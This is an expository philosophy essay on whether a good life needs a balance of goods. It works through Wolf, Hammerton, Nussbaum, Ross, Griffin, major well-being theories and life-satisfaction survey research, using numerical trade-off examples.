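Wolf explicitly rejects reading her essay as a defence of well-roundedness. If her objection to the moral saint were a lack of well-roundedness, she says, someone could fairly reply that being well rounded is no more important than having all the moral virtues. She finds the saint more troubling than an obsessive swimmer or pianist. A swimmer can weigh the Olympics against everything else she might do and decide that the sacrifice is worth it. The saint's desire to be good demotes other desires rather than just outweighing them, so giving them up is no longer really a choice.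 A saint may still play golf if a good game would secure a large donation, but can treat such interests only as happy accidents.

In terms of welfare functions, the swimmer puts a very high weight on swimming, while the saint gives morality strict priority. Wolf's criticism of the saint is therefore weak evidence against one-sided lives in general. Some of her evidence also concerns qualities people admire, such as Katharine Hepburn's grace and Paul Newman's "cool". As with Kerry's life, we can admire these qualities without thinking they make a life better for the person who has them.

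Other philosophers have questioned whether saints' lives are barren. Adams (1984), in *Saints*, replied that the people we first think of as saints were rarely dull, and that some great joys are available only to saints. Carbonell (2009), in *What Moral Saints Look Like*, considered a living example and found the life much less bleak than Wolf's portrait. If real saints have friendship, joy and absorbing work, they are counterexamples to Wolf's description of saints. But their lives then contain a mix of goods, so they don't show that a life with only one good can go well.

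The case for one-sided lives is stronger when the person achieves something extraordinary. Poor health limited Charles Darwin to about three hours of work a day, and he lost his early love of poetry. The philosopher Hastings Rashdall asked who would wish, even for Darwin's own sake, that he had given one of those hours to politics or philanthropy. He also asked who would give up the discovery of the origin of species so that Darwin could go on enjoying Wordsworth. But Darwin reportedly told one of his daughters that if he could live again, he would read a few lines of poetry every day.

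Rashdall and Darwin disagree less than they seem to, because Rashdall imagines Darwin losing a third of his working time, whereas Darwin would have given up a few minutes of it. When someone has almost none of a good, adding a small amount can greatly improve the balance while taking little from their other goods. In the table of ten-hour timetables, a complete specialist who moves one hour away from their main pursuit loses only half a unit of it, and their square-root score rises from 3.87 to 4.81. Rashdall's judgement should also be treated with caution, because Darwin's discoveries benefited millions of other people, and those benefits don't count towards how well his own life went.

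### Meaning and well-being from the same goods

Hammerton, in *Well-Being and Meaning in Life*, thinks that Rashdall and Darwin were each right about something different. He starts from a puzzle. Many philosophers believe that how meaningful a life is differs from how well it goes for the person living it, but theories of meaning and theories of well-being usually list the same goods. Hammerton suggests that the difference is in how the goods combine:

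- **Meaning** depends only on the total quantity of the goods in a life.
- **Well-being** depends on both their total quantity and how well balanced they are.

He argues that people want to make a mark on the world, and that the size of the mark depends on how much good a life contains, whether of one kind or several. In the ten-hour example, someone seeking the most meaningful life would spend eight hours on one good and two on the other, for a total of 16. Someone seeking the most well-being, as measured by the square-root function, would spend seven hours on one and three on the other.

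Hammerton suggests that added imbalance does more harm when a life is already lopsided. He gives no formula for well-being, but one with this feature is *x* + *y* − *k*(*x* − *y*)², where *x* and *y* are the amounts of two goods and *k* sets how much imbalance matters. One of his examples is a preference for five units of each good over three of one and eight of the other. The balanced life scores 10 and the other scores 11 − 25*k*, so the formula gives this preference if *k* is above 0.04.

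A separate penalty for imbalance can make it bad to gain something good. If *k* is above 0.2, a life with five units of each good is better than one with five of one and ten of the other. Hammerton takes no position on whether this could ever be right. Even with a smaller *k*, further gains in the more plentiful good eventually make the life worse. Hurka's bent indifference curves don't have this implication, because they allow more of a good to always be an improvement. The product form gives Hammerton's preference without any penalty, by 25 to 24, but the square-root form doesn't. In the CES formula with equal weights, his preference requires an elasticity of substitution below about 1.2, so he needs a stronger concern for balance than Ben does.

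Hammerton's rules fit his main examples. An exceptional moral leader with little time for knowledge, art or love may have the same total quantity of goods as a moderately successful all-rounder. Hammerton considers the two lives equally meaningful, but thinks the all-rounder's is better to live. Einstein's extraordinary but lopsided life was highly meaningful, and Hammerton doesn't think Leonardo's breadth made his life more meaningful than lopsided lives of similar calibre.

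Hammerton also considers Parfit, who as a young man wrote poetry, played jazz trumpet and edited a student magazine. Parfit later devoted himself almost entirely to philosophy, and he and his partner took only two holidays in 35 years. Hammerton judges that this made Parfit's life more meaningful but less good for him. He argues that a lack of pleasure can't fully explain why it was less good, because Parfit clearly enjoyed philosophy, and the life would seem unattractive even if it had been just as pleasant as a more varied one.

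Another of his cases is a freedom fighter who dies for her cause. Her death adds a large amount of one or two goods, such as moral virtue, while a longer life would have brought more kinds of good. Dying could therefore add meaning while reducing her well-being. This explanation works only if the sacrifice makes her life less balanced. Suppose a painter has 20 units of artistic achievement and one of moral virtue, and can either die for a cause and gain five units of virtue or live on and gain six more of art. Living is more meaningful because it gives the higher total, 27 to 26. But dying gives better balance, and if well-being is the product of the two goods, it is better for her by 120 to 26. Most people would think the reverse, that the sacrifice adds meaning but is worse for her.

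Using only the total to measure meaning is also questionable, because it implies that a long enough life of minor achievements would be more meaningful than Einstein's. Hammerton also discusses the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's view that pleasure doesn't directly make life more meaningful. If two people waste their lives watching old sitcoms, and one enjoys salty snacks slightly more, that person's life seems slightly better to live but no more meaningful. Hammerton allows that meaning may depend only on the goods other than pleasure. But then meaning and well-being wouldn't involve exactly the same goods, and that difference could explain some of the cases that he explains by different rules.

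### Minimum levels

On a balancing view, it may take more and more of one good to make up for a shortage of another. Some philosophers think that when a good falls below a certain level, no amount of another can make up for it. Kraut describes a man who has deep knowledge of physics, world-changing projects, exemplary moral character and plenty of enjoyment, but no close friends. When this man feels that he is missing something important, it would be odd to tell him that friendship would give him nothing he doesn't already have. Kraut is arguing against Hurka's suggestion that friendship is valuable because it involves pleasure, knowledge, achievement and virtue.

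This case supports counting friendship as a separate good, but other goods could still fully replace it. Ana can agree that the man lacks something worth 10 units and still think that his other goods more than make up for it. To deny this, we need a claim about amounts of goods as well as kinds.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum makes such a claim about capabilities, which are the things people are actually able to do and be. Her list of ten includes bodily health, affiliation, play and practical reason. She holds that each has a threshold, and that a society cannot make up for leaving someone below one threshold by giving them more of another capability. A government that denies people freedom of association, for example, cannot make up for it with better health care.

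Nussbaum's theory is about what a just society owes people, and a person may have a capability without using it. Someone who is fasting, unlike someone who is starving, has the capability to be well nourished. Her thresholds therefore don't directly specify how much health or friendship a good life contains. But a theory of well-being could use the same structure, so that a life goes badly if it lacks a minimum amount of any one component.

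A threshold doesn't settle how to trade goods above it. Suppose a good life needs at least three units of each of two goods, and each of the ten hours again yields one unit. Any division from (7, 3) to (3, 7) meets both thresholds. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the linear function is now highest at (7, 3) instead of (10, 0), while the product form is still highest at (6, 4) and the minimum form at (5, 5). Someone maximizing a linear function with thresholds therefore meets both thresholds but still puts all the remaining time into one good, so adding thresholds doesn't create a general preference for balance.

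Thresholds also leave open what to do when nobody can meet them all. If each good had a minimum of six units, ten hours would not be enough. Nussbaum calls such choices tragic, since any option leaves someone without something they are entitled to. Counting the minimums a life meets would make (10, 0) as good as (6, 4), since each meets one. Adding up the shortfalls would rule out (10, 0) but treat (6, 4) and (5, 5) as equally good. Minimizing the largest shortfall would make (5, 5) the best.

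### Priority over any amount

Some philosophers give one good priority over another at every level, not only below a minimum. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), W. D. Ross held that no amount of pleasure is equal in value to any amount of virtue. He was writing about what is good in itself, and someone could accept his ranking without thinking that virtue is always better than pleasure for the virtuous person.

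A ranking like Ross's is called lexical because it works like alphabetical order in a dictionary. Pleasure matters only when two lives contain exactly the same amount of virtue, just as the second letter matters only when two words have the same first letter. No amount of pleasure makes up for any loss of virtue, so there is no trade-off rate between them. Two lives with different amounts of virtue or pleasure are never equally good, so each indifference curve is a single point.

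Strict priority therefore also leads to a corner solution. Someone who gives *x* strict priority over *y* spends all ten hours on *x*, as long as each hour produces at least a little more of it. Someone with a linear function also chooses (10, 0) when *x* has the higher weight, but switches to *y* if an hour on *y* becomes productive enough. Someone with strict priority never switches, even if an hour could yield either a thousandth of a unit of *x* or a million units of *y*. Wolf's saint, who can enjoy golf only when it happens to serve morality, chooses in this way.

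John Stuart Mill's view of higher pleasures sounds similar but can be weaker. In *Utilitarianism*, he wrote that one pleasure is higher than another if people who know both would not give it up for any quantity of the other that "their nature is capable of". Because human beings can enjoy only so much, this can be true even if the trade-off rate between the two pleasures is constant and finite. For example, if a life has room for at most 50 units of a lower pleasure, and one unit of a higher pleasure is worth 100 units of the lower, then no possible quantity of the lower pleasure makes up for losing one unit of the higher.

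James Griffin, in *Well-Being* (1986), preferred to say that enough of one good can outrank any amount of another, which leaves room for trade-offs involving smaller amounts. Consider the function *x* + 4*y*/(*y* + 1), where *y* always contributes less than 4. Four more units of *x* are worth more than any amount of *y*, but one unit of *x* is not. If each hour produces one unit of either good, the best use of ten hours is to spend nine on *x* and one on *y*, which scores 11, while spending all ten on *x* scores 10. So a good can have priority in Griffin's sense without taking all of a maximizer's time.

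### Small differences at the boundary

Thresholds and strict priority both attach great importance to tiny differences. Suppose there are two goods, the minimum for each is 3 units, and meeting both minimums takes priority over everything else. A life with 3 units of each good is then better than a life with 2.99 units of one and 1,000 of the other. If virtue has strict priority over pleasure, tiny differences matter this much at every level, because a life with a thousandth of a unit more virtue is always better, however much pleasure the other life contains.

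Hurka raises the same difficulty about thresholds of quality. Some people think that trivial knowledge, such as the number of blades of grass on a lawn, has no value, and a theory could reflect this by counting only items of knowledge above a certain level of significance. But then a large number of items just below the level would be worth less in total than a single item just above it, which Hurka finds counterintuitive. He prefers to give every item some value, but very little to trivial ones.

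One reply is that a sharp political threshold can be useful even if nothing important changes exactly at the line. A country can set its voting age at eighteen without assuming that people's judgment suddenly improves at that age. This is a reasonable defence of a legal minimum, but it doesn't help someone who believes that a person's life becomes much better when they cross the line.

Another reply is that the boundary is vague. There may be no exact number of friends or years of education that is enough, just as there is no exact number of hairs a person must lose to be bald. This makes the view easier to believe, since nobody has to say that 2.99 units are too few and 3 are enough. But it also means that there may be no fact about which of two lives is better if one falls in the vague range.

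We could instead make the penalty for falling below the minimum grow gradually. If each missing unit subtracts 10 points, someone with 2.99 of the required 3 units loses only a tenth of a point. But if other goods can add value without limit, enough of them can make up for any shortfall. Limiting how much value they can add prevents this, as in Griffin's kind of priority. The function *x* + 4*y*/(*y* + 1) has no sudden jumps, but no amount of *y* can make up for losing four units of *x*.

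Small steps in quality raise a further problem. Suppose that enough Mozart outranks any amount of muzak, and that Parfit's series of barely worse kinds of music connects the two. If we can compare all amounts of all the kinds, the series must contain two neighbours such that enough of the better kind outranks any amount of the barely worse one. The better neighbour is the last kind in the series of which some amount, say 100 hours, outranks any amount of muzak. For any amount of the next kind down, some amount of muzak is at least as good. The 100 hours outrank that amount of muzak, so they also outrank any amount of the next kind.

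Parfit found such breaks hard to believe, but a ceiling on the value of each kind can produce one even when neighbouring kinds differ only slightly. Suppose *n* hours of the better kind are worth 10*n*/(*n* + 1), and *n* hours of the worse kind are worth 9.9*n*/(*n* + 1). One hour of the better kind is then worth 5 and one hour of the worse is worth 4.95, a difference of one per cent. But 100 hours of the better kind are worth slightly more than 9.9, which no amount of the worse kind can reach. The better kind gains this priority, however, at a point where further hours of it can add very little, less than 0.1 in total.

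Ross could reply that no such series connects virtue with pleasure, because they are too different for small steps to lead from one to the other. That may be true, but virtue comes in small amounts. If being very slightly more punctual makes someone even slightly more virtuous, strict priority implies that this improvement outranks decades of happiness. Griffin's view doesn't imply this, because it gives priority only to a large enough amount of the higher good.

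## What each theory of well-being implies about trade-offs among goods

A theory's list of goods limits how goods can combine. Ross could give virtue priority over pleasure because he thought both were good, but a hedonist can't weigh virtue against pleasure because hedonism counts only pleasure as good for people. Hedonism comes close to settling the shape of the welfare function, while under other theories the shape depends on each person's preferences or is left open.

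### Hedonism

According to hedonists, friendship and knowledge benefit people only by causing pleasure. If well-being is the total amount of pleasure, a unit of pleasure from a friend is worth as much as a unit from a magazine, so the two sources are perfect substitutes per unit of pleasure, though not necessarily per hour. A hedonist might divide ten hours between friends and reading because the tenth hour of either would be less enjoyable than the first hour of the other. But if a machine gave more pleasure per hour than anything else, and its effect never faded, it would be best to spend all ten hours on the machine. This would be true even if each extra unit of pleasure added less to well-being than the one before, because the machine would still produce the most pleasure in total.

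The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests how hedonists could explain why people resist such conclusions. People who consciously try to maximize their own pleasure can't lose themselves in reading or games, so they probably enjoy life more if they believe these activities are valuable in themselves. Hedonists can therefore expect people to believe in several goods, and perhaps to want a balance of them, even if only pleasure matters. This gives hedonists some reason to distrust intuitions about well-rounded lives, but no reason to reject the machine, which would work whatever its user believed.

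Hedonists also have to explain what a unit of pleasure is. Parfit denies that the pleasures of quenching a thirst, solving a problem and reading a tragedy share any distinctive quality. On the view he calls preference-hedonism, one experience is better for someone than another if they prefer it. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he preferred thinking in torment to being confusedly euphoric, so on this view thinking in torment was better for him. How much euphoria would make up for a loss of clear thought depends on his preferences. If he had preferred a day with some of each to a day of only one, the mixed day would have been best for him, so preference-hedonism can be balance-valuing about experiences.

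Qualitative hedonism, Mill's view that some pleasures are higher in quality than others, changes how pleasures trade off but doesn't by itself favour a mix. If a unit of pleasure from Shakespeare counts for a hundred units of a lower pleasure, the welfare function is still linear. If it outranks any amount of the lower pleasure, Shakespeare has strict priority. In both cases, if an hour yields one unit of either pleasure, a maximizer with ten hours spends them all on Shakespeare.

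Mill's test could support a different trade-off, because people who know both reading and swimming might prefer a mix to either alone. But critics have long objected that qualitative hedonism isn't really hedonism. If a pleasure's nobility makes it more valuable without making it more pleasant, then something other than pleasantness matters. If nobility makes it more pleasant, then the total already includes that extra pleasantness, and pleasures are perfect substitutes again.

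### Desires and overall judgements

According to desire theories, how goods combine depends on what the person wants. If Ana wants a life like Jerry's and Ben wants one like Kerry's, each may be right about their own life.

Parfit distinguishes two ways of determining well-being from desires. A *summative* theory assigns a positive number to each fulfilled desire and a negative number to each unfulfilled one, weighted by the desire's intensity, and adds them up. A *global* theory counts only preferences about a whole life, or about some part of a life considered as a whole.

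Parfit uses a case of addiction to contrast the summative and global desire theories. Someone offers to inject you with a drug that will make you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. You will always have enough of the drug, and neither the desire nor the injection will be pleasant or painful. If each morning's fulfilled desire counts for 10 and your dislike of being addicted counts for −3 a day, then on the summative theory you gain 7 a day, or more than 76,000 over thirty years. On the global theory, you are worse off, because you would prefer a life without the addiction. Parfit thinks the summative verdict is implausible.

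If a summative theory were revised to ignore desires that people would rather not have, it would absurdly imply that great pain can't be bad for anyone. Someone in great pain strongly wants the pain to stop, but would rather not have that desire, so the revised theory would ignore it.

The summative theory adds up value across desires, but not necessarily across goods. If Ben strongly wants friendship and achievement together, and doesn't want either alone, neither benefits him without the other. Even so, satisfying enough desires for drug injections could make up for losing both, because the total value of the injections has no limit. Someone trying to maximize well-being could therefore do very well by giving people strong desires that are easy to satisfy.

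On the global theory, Ben's preferences can rank a life with friendship and achievement above any number of injections. But the theory doesn't require people to want a mix. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a brilliant mathematician who knows all about her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. If she would also most prefer that life overall, it is the best one for her on a global theory.

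People's preferences can also depend on the life they lead. Parfit imagines choosing between a party and an evening at home with *King Lear*, where he would be glad of whichever he chose. If only the preferences he ended up with counted, each evening would be better than the other. He avoids this contradiction by comparing how strong his preference would be in each case. If he would be mildly glad to have gone to the party but very glad to have stayed at home, the evening with *King Lear* is better for him.

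The same could happen with whole lives. A scholar might have cared more about building things than about knowledge if she had become an engineer. Her indifference curves would then depend on which career she chose, and a ranking made from within one career wouldn't settle which life was better for her. For people whose preferences stay the same, a global theory needs only a ranking of lives. But that ranking may not determine whether two goods are complements in Edgeworth and Pareto's sense, since that depends on the scale used to measure well-being.

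Life-satisfaction theories are close to the global theory, because people often judge their life by comparing it with the life they want. The trade-offs these theories imply depend on how people form that judgement. Suppose someone rates her work at 9 out of 10, her health at 6 and her friendships at 3. She would rate her life at 6 if she averaged them, or at 3 if she judged it by its worst part. If she has just had a good day at work, she may rate it at 9. A theory that treats her judgement as authoritative provides no way to determine which method is correct.

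Someone trying to maximize her satisfaction with her life could also raise it by changing how she judges her life rather than changing the life itself. Some versions of the life-satisfaction theory exclude this by requiring her judgement to be informed and free of manipulation. But her judgement could meet both requirements whether she averages the parts of her life or looks only at the worst one.

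### Objective lists

An objective list doesn't determine how its goods trade off without a rule for combining them. Fletcher (2013), in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, lists achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue, and makes no claim about their relative importance. He notes that someone who accepts this list could think either that enough of any one good is sufficient for a good life, or that a life can't be good without certain items, however much it contains of the others.

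Fletcher classifies hedonism as a list theory whose list has one item. Hedonism settles so much about trade-offs partly because it has only one good and so doesn't need a rule for combining several. Adding knowledge to the list would make such a rule necessary.

Hooker goes further than most list theorists by assuming that each good has diminishing returns. He uses this assumption to argue that friendship is a separate good and not just a kind of achievement. Suppose that a good's contribution to well-being is the square root of its amount, and that someone with 100 units of achievement and no friends gains nine units of friendship. If friendship is only a kind of achievement, her well-being rises from 10 to about 10.4. If it is a separate good, her well-being rises to 13. Hooker thinks a first friendship would benefit such a person enormously, so he concludes that friendship must be a separate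 good.

This argument uses an assumption about diminishing returns to help decide which goods are on the list. It fails on Ana's view that nine more units add 9 in either case. Someone who regards friendship as a kind of achievement could also reply that returns diminish separately for each kind of achievement. A first friendship would then add a lot to a life full of professional success, just as a first work of art might.

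Hooker thinks we feel sympathy for people who lack one of his goods without having more of another to compensate, which suggests that the goods can at least partly replace each other. He also suggests that perhaps no amount of passive pleasure, such as the pleasure of a nightly drink, is worth choosing over a significant amount of the other goods. A formula that adds the square roots of the amounts of each good, with a ceiling on what passive pleasure can contribute, would fit both remarks and his assumption of diminishing returns. But someone could accept all five of his goods and reject that formula.

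### Perfectionism and balance over a lifetime

Perfectionists derive their list of goods from human nature, but this does not settle how the goods combine. As von Kriegstein explains in *Perfection and Success* (2024), they start from the principle that it is good for people to develop and exercise any capacity central to human nature. They then need to specify which capacities are central and what counts as developing and exercising them. Neither the principle nor these specifications determine how to compare someone who develops one capacity to an extraordinary degree with someone who develops several moderately well.

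A life with every capacity fully developed ranks highest whether we add the capacities, multiply them or count only the least developed one. But people with limited time have to choose among imperfect lives, which the three rules rank differently. So the fact that a perfect human being would have every capacity fully developed doesn't show that people should try to develop them all.

A perfectionist could adopt whichever rule for combining goods best matches our judgements about particular lives, such as Hurka's balancing view. But this would weaken one of the main arguments for perfectionism, that it explains those judgements. Von Kriegstein argues that if perfectionists adjust their account of human nature until it gives a plausible list of goods, the plausibility of the list is no evidence for perfectionism. The same objection applies if they choose a rule because it favours the right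 lives.

In *Epistemic Welfare Bads and Other Failures of Reason*, Kauppinen (2022) bases perfectionism on the capacities that define who a person is, including reason and the capacity for feeling. He thinks people flourish when they achieve the aims of these capacities to a sufficient degree, which suggests a minimum level for each. He also thinks practical reason aims at a harmonious set of worthwhile ends. A physicist whose ends all belong to physics could have a very harmonious set, so harmony doesn't require variety.

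Kauppinen (2009) argues more directly for balance in *Working Hard and Kicking Back*, which discusses Dan Haybron's example of Angela, a distinguished British diplomat. At 62 she could retire to Tuscany with her husband and enjoy good food, company and books. Instead she accepts a taxing assignment, retires six years later and dies five years after that. Haybron thinks retiring early would have been better for her, even though the assignment made fuller use of her abilities. He takes the case to be a counterexample to perfectionism.

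Kauppinen replies that perfectionists should consider Angela's whole life, not just the years ahead. Her career had neglected her social and emotional capacities, which would have been central to her retirement. He then imagines another Angela, who has taken it easy all her life and is offered her first serious diplomatic post at 62. He thinks she would be better off accepting it. The second case is more useful evidence, because a hedonist can explain the first by the pleasures of Tuscany. But we may easily mistake our admiration of the second Angela's late achievement for a judgement about what is good for her.

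Kauppinen illustrates his view with three capacities, each with a lifetime level of up to 100. He weights them by 1.5, 1 and 0.8, then subtracts the sum of the distances between each level and the average of the three.

| | Levels | Weighted sum | Penalty for imbalance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing as a diplomat | 80, 50, 20 | 186 | 60 | 126 |
| Retiring early | 60, 50, 37 | 169.6 | 24 | 145.6 |

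(The second penalty is one lower than the figure Kauppinen prints.) Early retirement comes out better, although its weighted sum is lower. The formula doesn't always favour balance, and Kauppinen thinks Einstein was right to neglect his physique. Given his talents, Einstein would have lost a lot in physics and gained little in football if he had spent time on football.

Like Hammerton's penalty, this one can make a life worse for gaining something good. If only the least important capacity is above average, another unit of it adds 0.8 to the weighted sum but about 1.3 to the penalty. Kauppinen mentions a weaker version that subtracts only the shortfalls below the average. This halves the penalty, so another unit of any capacity always improves a life. Early retirement still scores higher, but only by 157.6 to 156.

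Balance over a lifetime also differs from balance at each time. Suppose someone has two days with five free hours each, and spends the first day entirely on *x* and the second entirely on *y*. If we multiply her total hours on *x* by her total hours on *y*, she scores 25, the same as if she had divided each day evenly. If we multiply the hours within each day and add the results, she scores 0, whereas dividing each day evenly would have scored 12.5. A person who cares only about lifetime balance can therefore specialize for decades, provided she later makes up for what she neglected.

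Kauppinen describes two versions of this view. On one, people can choose when each capacity takes the leading role. On the other, the best time depends on natural stages of life, so it would have been better for the second Angela to do her diplomatic work when she was younger. On both versions, the best choice now depends on the past, whereas Ana thinks an hour of friendship adds the same amount whether or not a person has spent forty years without it.

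### Value fulfilment

Valerie Tiberius holds that people's lives go well to the extent that they fulfil their values over the long term. Their values are the projects, relationships and ideals they care about and judge to be good. According to a review of her 2018 book, *Well-Being as Value Fulfillment*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she doesn't treat all values as equally appropriate. A person's values should suit their desires and emotions, survive reflection, and be possible to fulfil together over time. For example, someone obsessed with money or fame may do worse overall because the obsession interferes with their other values.

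The last condition concerns whether a person's values are compatible, so it supports balance less than it may seem to. It gives a parent reason to avoid a hobby that leaves no time for the children. But it gives no reason to care about several things, because a person with only one value has no conflict between values to avoid.

Tiberius's example of Dahlia shows that her theory also needs a rule of combination. Dahlia neglects everything else she values to fight climate change. Tiberius thinks Dahlia sacrifices her well-being, because she gives up long-term fulfilment for what she values most at the moment. The reviewer questions this, because if Dahlia couldn't live with herself otherwise, complete devotion to the cause might be the most fulfilling life available to her.

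Suppose that Dahlia gives weights of 0.7 to the climate, 0.2 to her friends and 0.1 to music, and that an hour yields one unit of any of them. If her fulfilment is the weighted sum of the three, she does best to spend all her time on the climate, and she sacrifices nothing by doing so. If it is the product of the three amounts, each raised to the power of its weight, she does best to spend seven of every ten hours on the climate, two on her friends and one on music, and spending all ten on the climate gives her a score of zero. We therefore can't tell from Dahlia's priorities whether she has sacrificed anything unless they also cover how the three goods combine.

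The University of Kansas' *New philosophical theory of personal well-being introduced in latest 'Oxford Handbook'* (2026) describes a new chapter in which Raibley and Tiberius develop the theory further. They hold that caring about things wholeheartedly is good in itself, as is realizing what one cares about. Raibley warns that people in status-seeking jobs may build up money and relationships but have no time to enjoy them. He adds that realizing values takes a network of traits, skills and relationships.

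### Causal reinforcement and complementarity in value

Bishop (2012), in *The Network Theory of Well-Being*, makes networks of this kind the basis of well-being. His example is Felicity, who has close friends, keeps fit and does well at work. Her optimism helps her succeed, and her success makes her more optimistic. Bishop calls such a self-sustaining cluster a positive causal network and thinks people are better off the stronger their networks are. A network is stronger if it can last longer and survive in a wider range of circumstances.

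More friends or more success will usually strengthen a network, but too much of some goods can weaken one. Great optimism, for example, can lead people in dangerous places to take reckless risks. Bishop also counts fragments toward a person's well-being, which are states that could be significant links in a network for that person. George, who has no positive network, is still better off enjoying a silent comedy than brooding over his misery, so goods can have some value on their own. But a friendship adds nothing in itself to the life of Arthur, a misanthrope who cannot thrive in relationships.

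Felicity's life shows that friendship and success reinforce each other causally, in that having one tends to produce more of the other. It doesn't show that they are complements in value, which is a further claim about what the resulting amounts are worth.

Suppose every unit of friendship produces half a unit of success, and every unit of success produces half a unit of friendship. If Felicity gains one unit of friendship from outside, the two goods keep raising each other until she has 1⅓ more units of friendship and ⅔ of a unit more success. Ana, who adds the two, says that Felicity's well-being has risen by 2 instead of 1, and she can say this without thinking that either good makes the other more valuable.

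This reinforcement also gives Ana no reason to divide her time evenly. Ten hours on friendship would produce 13⅓ units of friendship and 6⅔ of success, and five hours on each would produce ten units of both, so her total is 20 either way. Ben multiplies the two amounts, so he still prefers the even split, but only by 100 to 89, compared with 25 to 0 without the reinforcement. When goods strongly promote each other, even someone who values balance loses little by concentrating on one.

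In Bishop's own theory, well-being depends on the causal links among goods as well as their amounts, so the theory isn't a welfare function in the usual sense. Suppose Felicity and another woman have equal amounts of friendship, success and optimism. Felicity's goods support one another, while the other woman's come from separate strokes of luck. Any rule that uses only the amounts gives the two women the same score, but Bishop's theory ranks Felicity higher because her network of goods is more robust.

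This is plausible if we expect Felicity's good fortune to last longer. But suppose nothing ever goes wrong for either woman, and they have the same experiences, friendships and successes until they die. It is hard to see how robustness that Felicity never needed made her life better. Bishop would give this intuition limited weight, because he thinks a theory of well-being should also make sense of psychological research. But evidence that happiness and friendship causally reinforce each other fits equally well with the view that well-being is simply the sum of separate goods, so it does not favor Bishop's view.

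### The theories compared

The table takes each theory in a simple form and considers a maximizer that can change people's attitudes as well as their circumstances.

| Theory | Implied shape | What a maximizer would produce | What could change that verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative hedonism | Perfect substitutes per unit of pleasure | The most pleasure, possibly from one source | Boredom or tiredness; measuring pleasure by preferences |
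| Qualitative hedonism | A better exchange rate or strict priority for higher pleasures | As much higher pleasure as possible | Experienced judges who prefer a mix |
| Summative desire theory | Additive across desires | Many strong desires that are easy to fulfil | A limit on what repeated desires can add |
| Global desire theory | The shape of the person's ranking of lives | The life the person most prefers, balanced or not | Better information; preferences that depend on the life led |
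| Life-satisfaction theory | Depends on how the person forms the judgement | A favourable judgement, with or without a better life | Requiring an informed judgement free of manipulation |
| Objective list theory | None until someone adds a rule | A corner under a linear rule, otherwise often a mix | Diminishing returns, minimum levels or complementarity |
| Perfectionism | None from human nature alone | One great excellence or all-round development, depending on the rule | Exceptional talent; counting past as well as future activities |
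| Hybrid theory | Worth and enjoyment are complements within each activity | Activities that are both worthwhile and enjoyed, perhaps only one | Some value for either part alone; diminishing returns to each activity |
| Value fulfilment | Depends on the person's priorities among compatible values | Long-term fulfilment, perhaps of a single cause | The rule for combining values; values that change |
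| Network theory | Depends on causal links as well as amounts | A robust cluster of states that support one another | Which states support one another for that person |

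## What surveys and experiments show about how the parts of life combine

Psychologists and economists have tested whether some of these shapes fit real lives. They usually ask people how satisfied they are with separate parts of life, such as work and family, and with life as a whole. They then look for the formula that best predicts the overall rating from the ratings of the parts. On a life-satisfaction theory, such a formula is close to a welfare function. On other theories, it only describes how people judge their lives, and those judgments may be wrong.

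### Predicting life satisfaction from its parts

Most of this research assumes that the parts add up. Rojas (2006), in *Life satisfaction and satisfaction in domains of life*, questioned that assumption using a 2001 survey of 1,535 people in Mexico, who rated their satisfaction with seven areas, including health, work, family and friendship. According to the World Database of Happiness' *Correlational findings*, the sum of the seven ratings correlated at 0.33 with life satisfaction among 579 of these people, accounting for about 11 per cent of the variation. This weak correlation isn't evidence against adding, because the areas could have unequal weights, the list could omit something important, and people don't always give the same answer twice.

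Rojas recommended a version of the CES formula, in which *d*₁ to *d*₇ are the seven ratings and *b*₁ to *b*₇ are their weights:

L = (b₁d₁^γ + … + b₇d₇^γ)^(δ/γ)

Like *r* earlier, γ determines how easily satisfaction in one area makes up for dissatisfaction in another. The other parameter, δ, determines what happens when all the ratings rise together. Doubling every rating multiplies predicted life satisfaction by 2^δ. If δ is less than 1, life satisfaction rises ever more slowly, but the trade-off rates between areas stay the same. So a survey can show diminishing returns overall even if the areas are perfect substitutes.

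Rojas suspected that the upper limit of the rating scale had biased his results. Suppose that life satisfaction is really *x* + *y*, but the questionnaire allows no answer above 10. For someone with three units of *y*, going from four units of *x* to seven raises the answer from 7 to 10. For someone with six units of *y*, the answer is 10 before and after. *x* therefore seems to add less when there is more of *y*, even though its real effect is the same.

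A simulation shows how a scale that stops at 10 can mislead. The artificial data followed a straight line with a slope of 0.25, plus random variation, and every value above 10 was changed to 10. Ordinary regression estimated the slope at 0.17 and found a highly significant but spurious downward curve. Censored regression, which treats an answer of 10 as "10 or more", estimated the slope at 0.23 and found no significant curve.

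The same correction made a difference to real answers from 4,670 pupils aged 11 to 17 at 58 schools in Catalonia. In 2005 they rated ten aspects of their lives, and life as a whole, from 0 to 10. The researchers grouped the ten aspects into four dimensions and compared a weighted sum, Rojas's formula, and a third formula that adds squares and products of the dimensions to the weighted sum. The third formula predicted life satisfaction best with or without the correction, even after a penalty for its extra terms. Rojas's formula predicted it better than the weighted sum without the correction, but worse with it.

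After the correction, none of the dimensions showed significant diminishing returns, and satisfaction with security and relationships had increasing returns. Satisfaction with health, living standards and achievements also counted for more among pupils who were satisfied with their knowledge and leisure. But this interaction was small, with a standardized coefficient of 0.05, compared with 0.27 to 0.31 for the separate effects of the three dimensions that mattered. It was also the only significant one of the six possible interactions. Answers about knowledge and leisure were only loosely related to each other, so it is hard to say which of the two is responsible.

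*Using non-linear models for a complexity approach to psychological well-being* (2008) had already reported that a formula with interactions predicted life satisfaction better than a linear one among 968 Catalan adolescents. Adding terms to a formula usually improves its fit to the sample used to estimate it, so the small coefficients in the larger survey are a better guide to how much interactions matter.

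The correction assumes that a pupil who answers 10 could be more satisfied than the scale allows. Some researchers think satisfaction has a real maximum, because the nervous system can respond to stimulation only up to a limit. If they are right, the correction removes some flattening near the top that is real.

Ratings of satisfaction with friendship also don't measure how much friendship people have. Suppose someone with two close friends rates their friendships 8 and someone with six rates them 9. Life satisfaction could rise by the same amount with each point on the friendship scale, even though each additional friend adds less. The life satisfaction scale has a similar problem. *Individual Utilities of Life Satisfaction Reveal Inequality Aversion Unrelated to Political Alignment* (2026) points out that a step from 6 to 7 may not be worth the same to different people, and that the scale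 has no natural unit. Since rescaling well-being can create or remove interactions, an interaction as small as the one in Catalonia might disappear if the answers were numbered differently.

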